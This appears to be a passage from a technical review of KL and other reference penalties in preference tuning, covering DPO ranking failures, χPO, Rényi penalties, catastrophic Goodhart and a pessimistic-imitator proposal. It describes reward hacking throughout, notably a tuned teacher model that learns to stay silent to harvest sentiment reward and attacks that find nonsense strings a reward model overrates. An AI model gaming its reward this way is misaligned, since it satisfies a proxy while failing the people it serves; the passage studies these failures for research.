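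Singh and colleagues acknowledge that distribution constraints do well on the standard D4RL benchmarks. They estimate that divergence from the behaviour policy varies far less in D4RL's maze data than in their own, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 9 and 18, and argue that even the maze data don't require a constraint that varies by situation. Yet Gao and colleagues later reported large gains from a support constraint on D4RL's robot data, especially where the behaviour policy was mediocre. Part of the gain came from a better model of the behaviour policy. But when they gave the older log-probability penalty the same model, the support constraint still did better in every environment. Variation across situations may thus be only one reason why copying the behaviour policy's proportions does harm.

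### Errors inside the support

Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) write in *LASER* that a KL penalty can make a policy overly conservative, as the critics argue, but they also find a problem with the critics' remedy. A policy can stay entirely within the support and still fail, because value estimates are sometimes wrong there too. In a simple task that required moving around a wall, their support-constrained policy settled on a single action with a falsely high value and got stuck.

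Zhang and colleagues solve this by rewarding randomness, which stops the policy from putting all its probability on one overrated action. A network first learns to turn random points from a simple region, such as a ball, into actions like those in the data. The policy then learns which points to choose, and it earns a bonus for spreading its choices over the region. Using the same settings throughout, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested across 40 benchmark tasks.

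This bonus for even choices can amount to a KL penalty. If the network learned from points spread evenly over the region, choosing points evenly reproduces the behaviour policy. Because the network maps points to actions one to one, the bonus then equals a KL penalty on departing from that policy, up to a constant. Offline reinforcement learning therefore hasn't simply replaced KL penalties with support constraints. Even inside the support, a learner with unreliable estimates benefits from some pull towards the data.

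### Pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order

Preference tuning of language models usually applies one value of β to every prompt. A support-based penalty could in principle let a model abandon a common bad answer without making rare ones more likely. But the best-known evidence that the reference locks in flaws, from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), concerns the ordinary DPO loss.

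They measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of preference pairs for which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the publicly available models they tested, with or without preference tuning, scored below 60% on common datasets. Tuning seemed to make little difference. On one set of pairs with several human votes each, DPO raised Zephyr's score from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%.

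Answer length partly explains the scores below 50%. A model computes an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its word pieces, so longer answers tend to be less probable, yet people usually prefer them. If every piece has a probability of 0.6, an answer of 50 pieces is about $10^{11}$ times as probable as one of 100. Correcting for length raised both models' scores to between 53% and 55%, and tuning again made almost no difference.

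Chen and colleagues then ran DPO on an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They used three models that are small and old by current standards (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) and repeated each run three times. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because the models became more confident about pairs they already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

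The structure of the loss helps explain why. For a given pair, let $c$ be the reference model's log-odds in favour of the worse answer, and let $m$ be the tuned model's log-odds in favour of the better one. The DPO loss for the pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big).$$

The tuned model ranks the pair correctly when $m$ is at least zero. Because the loss falls as $m$ grows, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. The table shows how far the loss must fall before the tuned model corrects a wrongly ranked pair.

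| Reference's log-odds for the worse answer, $c$ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.474 | 0.007 | about $10^{-22}$ |

A log-probability gap of 50 between two answers of 200 word pieces each requires an average advantage of only 28% in probability per piece. At β = 0.1, the loss on such a pair must fall by 99% before the model reverses its ranking of the two answers, and by then the pair's weight in training has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007.

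### How much of the failure comes from the penalty

Training won't necessarily stop short of the threshold. When the data record one person's choice as certain, the DPO loss keeps falling however far the odds move, so a model trained long enough on that pair alone would eventually reverse the order. Chen and colleagues also analyse identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO whose loss reaches zero when the log-odds have moved by $1/(2\tau)$ from the reference towards the better answer, where τ is a setting like β. If the reference favours the worse answer by more than that, a model with zero loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

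Chen and colleagues estimated what perfect training would achieve by applying the odds formula to the pairs with several human votes. They used five values of β between 0.01 and 10 for each of four models. The median ranking accuracy, without correcting for length, was 93% to 99%, whereas the actual models scored 40% to 42%. If the penalty's best policy would rank nearly all pairs correctly, most of the failure comes from training that stops far short of that policy.

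Those percentages are somewhat doubtful, though. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 999 to 1, but each pair had only four votes, which is too few to establish such odds. If 90% of people prefer an answer, four random people will all choose it about two times in three. The results for large β are also puzzling. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote changes the odds by only a factor of two, yet the lowest accuracy for three of the four models is 90% or 91%. Almost half of all pairs would have to be wrong by less than a factor of two, which is hard to believe for whole answers.

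The conclusion holds better at the small values of β that developers often use with DPO. A three-to-one vote moves the best policy's log-odds by 11 nats at β = 0.1 and by 110 nats at β = 0.01. Only the second shift would correct a pair with $c = 50$. At a small enough β, the reference no longer prevents the correction in principle, but it still influences the path of training because the weight on a pair fades as its odds move away from the reference's.

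Uneven data and a model with too little flexibility can also produce wrong rankings, even when the feedback is correct. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, worth 1, 2 and 0, and a model with only one adjustable parameter. Raising that parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. When the data contained 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third and only five of each other pair, DPO raised the parameter, and the second answer, which was the best, ended up with the lowest probability, 0.21. With ten comparisons of each pair, its probability was 0.48.

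### Ranking is different from answer quality

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. The metric compares two exact texts, and the model may almost never write either of them. A supervised flaw such as flattery is about how often the model gives a class of answers. DPO could make flattery rarer overall even if a particular flattering text remained more probable than a particular candid one.

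*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a tuned model can also acquire a flaw that the reference model lacks, even as its DPO loss falls. People slightly prefer answer A to answer B and strongly prefer both to answer C. The reference model gives only A and B, so the preference data contain only those two. Suppose the reference gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the tuned model gives A 9%, B 1% and C, the worst answer, 90%. The tuned model favours A over B by nine to one instead of three to two, so at β = 1 its DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. A KL divergence computed over the tuned model's own answers would be infinite because the reference never gives C, but the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the data.

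Chen and colleagues tested the connection between ranking and quality by varying the influence of the reference. They multiplied $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2, in steps of 0.25, and trained a Pythia 2.8B model with each. The factor determines which pairs get the most weight at the start of training. With a factor of 1, the ordinary DPO loss, all pairs have a weight of 0.5. With a factor of 0 and β = 0.1, a pair that the reference ranks wrongly by 50 nats has a weight of 0.993, and one it ranks correctly by the same margin has 0.007. A factor of 2 reverses these weights, so training concentrates on pairs the reference already ranks correctly.

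GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's. When the reference had a strong influence, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Among models that had moved far from the reference, those that ranked more pairs correctly won fewer comparisons. Within a single ordinary DPO run, ranking accuracy also kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

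This result weakens the case against the penalty, because loosening the tie to the reference corrected more rankings but made the answers worse. But it comes from one small model, one dataset and one automated judge, and a general win rate doesn't measure whether a specific flaw became rarer. Even with a factor of 0, training began from the supervised model, so any wrong rankings that remained after that run may have come from the starting point.

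### Should training concentrate on the pairs a model gets wrong?

In response to Chen and colleagues, *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested putting more weight and less weight on the pairs a model ranks wrongly. More weight produced worse models than ordinary DPO, and less weight produced better ones, the opposite of what one might expect if the reference locks in mistakes. With less weight, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 49.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 instructions, compared with 47.5% for DPO. After a correction for length, the figures were 54.7% and 48.2%.

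But Liu and colleagues define a wrongly ranked pair differently, using the reward implicit in DPO, which depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference. At the start of training this reward is zero for every answer, so no pair counts as wrong, however badly the supervised model ranks it. Suppose the supervised model prefers flattery by 90 to 1 and training reduces this to 80 to 1. Liu and colleagues would count the pair as correctly ranked, while Chen and colleagues would count it as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to put less weight on pairs that resist training, but it is little evidence about flaws inherited from the supervised model. The comparison was also uneven, because the weighting in favour of difficult pairs was much stronger than the weighting against them.

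A preference pair may be hard for the model to learn because its label is wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this possibility by keeping a pair at full weight when the model's ranking matches the label and adjusting the weight only when it doesn't. In simulations with some labels reversed, this method recovered the true preferences more accurately than the alternatives. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model on partly reversed labels, between 26% and 51% of the adjustment fell on the reversed ones. This was well above their share of the data, but much of the adjustment still fell on labels that had not been reversed.

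The more accurate a model's judgement, the more its disagreement with a label should count against the label. Suppose a quarter of all labels are wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. If the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, 57% of its disagreements with the labels are labelling errors, and its resistance to feedback is mostly useful. If it ranks only half of them correctly, the share is 25%, the same as in the data as a whole. The reference models that Chen and colleagues tested on Anthropic's pairs were close to the second case. Judged by the probabilities they gave to whole answers, their accuracies were between about 46% and 53%, so disagreement measured this way was hardly any evidence that a label was wrong.

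## The case that a KL penalty is the wrong safeguard

A reference penalty can preserve the flaws a model learned in supervised training and still let it exploit errors in the feedback. Some researchers think a KL penalty is especially likely to do both. They agree with its defenders that tuning should be cautious about unfamiliar answers, but argue that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much caution an answer needs.

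### Why a logarithm is too weak

Huang and colleagues ask how wrong a reward model can be about one policy's answers if it is accurate on the reference policy's. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the reference's answers. (Only errors in the difference between two scores matter, but the argument is the same.) Reweighting those answers by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and then applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

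$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2\right]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}},$$

where $C^{\pi}$ is the coverage coefficient. If a policy always gives one answer, to which the reference gives probability $p$, the coefficient is $1/p$. The possible error then grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$ as the answer becomes rarer, while the KL divergence grows only like $\log(1/p)$. The *chi-squared divergence* is the coverage coefficient minus one, up to a constant factor, so it grows faster than the error.

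Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. The table compares the largest possible error for such a single-answer policy with two penalties.

| Reference's probability of the answer | Largest possible error | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1.04 | 1,000,000 |

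The KL penalty is more than enough for the 1% answer. It is just enough for the one-in-a-billion answer, but only because the scores are bounded. If an answer's probability is between these two, the reward model could overrate it by more than the penalty. Raising β to 0.11 would make the penalty large enough, but the penalty for the 1% answer would then be half the range of scores. The chi-squared penalty is lower than the KL penalty for the 1% answer and far higher for the others.

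Subtracting a chi-squared penalty also limits the total damage. The expression $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however large $C$ is, so no policy can profit by more than that from the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues use this to show that the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi'}} + \beta\, C^{\pi'} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

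The first term accounts for the reward model underrating $\pi'$, the second is the penalty on $\pi'$, and the third is the gain from errors. Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}$ makes all three equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}$. This is a single-policy guarantee because the bound depends only on the coverage of $\pi'$.

### One extra term in DPO

The best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \times \max(r - t, 0)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $t$ is a threshold. Answers that score below $t$ get zero probability. This breaks the derivation of DPO, which recovers an answer's reward from the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability. When that ratio is zero, the reward could be anything below $t$.

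Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one, which stops any probability from reaching zero. Under the combined penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

DPO's loss uses the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for a response and the supervised model's. χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm and clips extreme differences in the resulting rewards. The rest of the loss stays the same.

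The extra term greatly reduces how far training can raise an answer's probability. If rewards span a range $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, the limit is $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has four possible answers. The reference gives a familiar answer, worth 0.5, half of the time and a worthless answer almost all the rest of the time. The other two answers are so rare that the $n$ recorded comparisons may well include neither. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner guesses wrongly which is which. The next table shows the best policies under the two penalties when $n = 1{,}000$ and the reference gives each rare answer one time in 2,000.

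| β | KL: familiar answer | KL: overrated answer | χPO: familiar answer | χPO: overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 86% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.05, DPO would reduce the familiar answer from 50% to 4% even though the data favour it. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of preferred answers in practice, and Huang and colleagues suggest this kind of extrapolation as a cause. But a KL penalty with β = 0.15 works well here, so the example shows only that χPO tolerates a wider range of settings. Their stronger claim, that sometimes no β makes DPO work, relies on a more elaborate construction.

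χPO does not loosen the hold of supervised flaws at a given β. Take the earlier case in which the supervised policy flatters 90 to 1 and people prefer candour three to one. The KL penalty's best policy is evenly split at a β of about 0.24, but χPO's is still mostly flattering there and reaches an even split only at about 0.022. A developer could afford that smaller β, though. Suppose that, for another prompt, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million garbled answer by two points. At those two settings, the garbled answer would have a probability of about 0.4% under the KL penalty and less than 0.01% under χPO.

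The guarantee holds only if the compared answers come from the reference policy, people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the language model can represent the best policy. The full bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for rewards spanning five points, so it is too loose to be informative for realistic amounts of data. The ideal β depends on the coverage of the best policy, which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if people's preferences don't come from hidden scores, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

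Like other forms of pessimism, χPO does not protect against a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for flattery. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to preference labels that are corrupted or altered for privacy, but it does not remove a shared bias either.

### How much difference it makes in practice

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the small model Pythia 1B as the reference. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with a baseline's. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

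| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much harder to ruin. With the usual settings for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The comparison at β = 0.005 also flatters χPO somewhat, because the same β makes its penalty stronger, and its models stayed much closer to the reference. The experiment, which Huang and colleagues call preliminary, supports χPO mainly as protection against a badly chosen β or overlong training.

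DPO's collapse may not be a fair test of KL penalties either. A KL divergence averages over the tuned model's own answers, whereas DPO trains on recorded ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) argues that methods like DPO enforce the KL penalty properly only if the model being trained writes the answers that people compare. On recorded data, the part of the loss meant to act as the penalty can instead increase the weight of answers outside the reference model's distribution, increasingly so as the tuned model drifts. Some of DPO's failures may therefore occur because the KL penalty is barely operating, rather than because it is too weak in principle.

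Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared explicit KL and chi-squared penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained language models on a small reward model's scores and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, the median score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, so almost all of the improvement over unpenalized training came from using either penalty. The gap between the medians is well within the noise, as the standard deviation between runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared.

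Other experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that what a penalty compares can matter more than the divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward favoured spending less on insulin, and small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the choice of dose left patients slightly worse off than under the reference policy, whichever divergence they used. Penalising changes in how often the patient reached each glucose level and received each dose cut the average harm by about a third, again with little difference between KL and chi-squared. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

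### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues also arrive at the chi-squared divergence, through a different argument. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the reference policy's behaviour. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over that behaviour, the true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. A policy that raises the proxy reward might lower the remainder, but its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy limits how far.

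Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case guarantee weak and work out the worst case exactly. If a policy gains $g$ in proxy reward, its gain in true reward is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and a policy gains 1 in proxy reward. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the policy must gain 0.8 in true reward, but at a divergence of 4, it could lose 0.24. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower bound on true reward and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five test environments.

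The developer still has to guess $r$, since nobody observes the true reward. Even if the average correlation is high, the proxy can be consistently wrong about one kind of answer. It might rank thousands of helpful and unhelpful answers correctly but still overrate flattery. The formula can account for this only by discounting every gain, including those from correcting the supervised policy's mistakes.

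### Rare answers with enormous scores

The arguments for chi-squared penalties concern the typical size of the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens if a few errors are enormous. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive $a$, the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. Financial returns are an example. Exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

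Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. Pick a high threshold $t$, and change the policy so that scores above $t$ have a total probability of $c/t$. Keep the proportions among those answers, and among the rest, as they were. The average score rises by roughly $c$ or more, because about $c/t$ of the probability has moved to answers scoring above $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

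$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. The average gain stays at $c$ or more, and $c$ can be any number.

The table shows this calculation for a gain of at least 10, with a heavy tail, $P(U>t) = 1/t^3$, and a light tail, $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | Coverage coefficient, heavy tail |
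|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference in all but one answer in 100,000, and that answer accounts for all of the policy's gain. The KL divergence is almost zero because it averages over the policy's answers, and nearly all of them are unchanged. The coverage coefficient does rise, so a chi-squared penalty would rule the policy out.

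Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such a policy approaches the reference policy's level as the divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore be as high as one likes while the true reward stays close to the reference level. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The result also holds for language models that generate text one token at a time, provided the reward depends only on the finished text.

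The opposite happens when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error's factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. The true reward therefore rises as if the reward model were perfect. If the true reward has no upper limit, a small enough β makes it arbitrarily high. Under these assumptions, a developer should want a weak penalty.

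This result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model's error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true quality, yet optimisation doesn't improve true quality at all. In the example, true quality follows a bell curve. The reward model is exact for unusually good and unusually bad answers, but its scores for ordinary answers contain errors with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores yields ordinary quality. Real errors probably depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this is why earlier experiments found over-optimisation even with reward models that seem light-tailed.

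### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That is far from the theorem's huge gains at little KL divergence, although a better search might find strings that Starling overrates more.

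There are other reasons to doubt that the catastrophe is close. A bounded reward prevents it, and a model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores are technically bounded. In practice, the risk depends on whether the tail is heavy over the range that training can reach. The theorem also shows that bad policies with high scores exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, perhaps improving true quality along the way. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as OpenAI's 2019 experiments did. Once a model reaches that target, it can raise its score further by making rare exploits more extreme, and training may favour this even at some loss of quality.

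Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence* of order α:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. Larger orders give more weight to the highest probability ratios. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for α above 1, fixing the Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, whereas fixing the KL divergence does not.

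To test this, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a small reward model's scores, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Because the small model's scores looked light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes extreme scores far more extreme. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and mostly levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

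In a later experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues used heavy tails that they had not added themselves. They trained a model to attack a reward model by finding sequences of word pieces that scored well even as nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while another reward model's scores for the same text rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both levelled off. This shows that a learned reward model can develop the problem under attack, but the set-up was artificial in another way, since the attacked reward model never received the prompts. All runs in both experiments used β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty. A stronger KL penalty might have done better too.

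### What an imitator cannot rule out

Changing the divergence doesn't help if the reference model itself is an unreliable guide to what is safe. Developers trust the people who wrote the example answers, at least to avoid certain kinds of harm. But the penalty compares the tuned model with a learned imitation of those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that being close to the imitation doesn't imply being close to the people. For example, the people might never take an action that the imitator takes once in 1,000 times. If the tuned model matches the imitator exactly, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

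An ideal imitator can't avoid such mistakes. Cohen and colleagues study one that considers every computable hypothesis about how its demonstrators behave, initially gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and updates by Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis $A$ that fits the data, there is another, $B$, under which the demonstrators behave exactly as in $A$ until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Because the event hasn't happened, the data can't distinguish $A$ from $B$, and the imitator can give $A$ more weight only for having a shorter description.

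If describing $B$ takes 30 bits more than describing $A$, the imitator must give $B$ at least $2^{-30}$ as much weight as $A$. Across all its hypotheses, it therefore puts at least about one billionth of its predictive weight on a switch to maximising reward. When the event occurs, a tuned model can make that switch while adding no more than $30 \log 2$, or about 21 nats, to its total KL divergence. This limit stays the same however long the model keeps maximising reward afterwards and however firmly the real demonstrators would have refused.

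More data about the demonstrators hardly helps. As the data grows, simple unprecedented events become scarcer, so describing one takes more bits. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result counts against KL penalties in general only if real models resemble this imitator. No one can run the ideal version, and a trained network has neither its complete set of hypotheses nor its exact bias towards short ones. The theorem also requires that the tuned model can find the reward-maximising policy and that this policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are not capable enough to fail in precisely this way, so they tested the weaker prediction that an imitator would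 tend not to rule out simple behaviour and that training would exploit this.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a language model without preference tuning, write a student's half of a conversation. A copy that they tuned by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's half. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1, and the teacher received the score as a reward. The conversation ended after 256 word pieces.

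The researchers built the tuned model so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the episode could never exceed a set budget, instead of choosing β. They used budgets of 10 and 20 nats, similar to or somewhat above the 6 to 10 nats OpenAI allowed its style models in 2019.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on its first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted empty turns, so further ones added very little KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. At 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher was silent less reliably.

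In GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons of the resulting conversations, the original Mixtral teacher beat the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. The 10-nat teacher beat the 20-nat one in 82.3%. Longer episodes had a lower average divergence per word piece, but empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, since a small average can hide a lasting change in behaviour.

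The experiment supports part of the theory, since a single early departure did redirect the imitator into a simple behaviour with little further KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues also argue that the people who wrote Mixtral's training text would almost never produce a teacher who keeps answering with silence. A KL limit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of real conversations has such a teacher. Their guess is plausible, but they couldn't measure it.

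Other parts of the theory remain untested. The theorem relies on reward maximisation itself having a short description, but silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being the best way to earn reward. The reward was also unusually poor, and scoring neutral replies at zero might have removed most of the incentive for silence. The final results included only six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward, and the judge was a weak model by current standards. The reference was a plain pretrained model, so the results don't show how often a supervised policy would leave similar openings.

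### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic imitator* as a better reference. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three hypotheses give the first a probability of 30%, 20% and zero, and the second 70%, 80% and 100%. The imitator then gives the first action zero probability and the second 70%. The remaining 30% is the chance that it hands the decision to a human.

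If the imitator's set of hypotheses includes the true description of the demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. The tuned model's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrators would never take, so any finite KL limit rules that action out. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true description stays in the set by including more hypotheses. The imitator then asks for help more often, though these requests become rare in the long run.

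Nobody knows how to build this for a language model. Finding the set requires assigning a probability to every computable hypothesis given all the data, which is impossible in practice. Several separately trained networks might approximate it, but they tend to share blind spots, and the guarantee fails if they all overrate the same harmful action. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

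Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would keep its demonstrators' flaws. If they flatter users, every plausible hypothesis about them gives flattery a high probability, and so does the imitator. It protects against behaviour the demonstrators would never show, but doesn't improve on what they usually do.

It is more practical to train a pessimistic reward model, which avoids overrating unfamiliar answers, and this could leave the tuned model freer to depart from the supervised policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. The tuned model did much better with the penalty when the reward model was an ordinary one, but better without it when the reward model was pessimistic.

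## The case for moving the reference or dropping it

When preference tuning begins, the supervised policy is usually the best model the developer has. After training has improved on it, a fixed penalty still keeps the new model close to the old one. Some developers therefore move the reference forward during training, and others remove the penalty. Both options are most attractive when the feedback stays reliable as the model changes, for example when a program can check the answers.

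### Resetting the reference

A *reference reset* replaces the reference policy with a copy of the model in training. A run with resets has four steps:

1. Use the supervised policy as both the starting point and the reference.
2. Train with penalty strength β for a fixed number of steps, or until progress stalls.
3. Copy the current model and make the copy the new reference. The model itself doesn't change, but its divergence from the reference falls to zero.
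4. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

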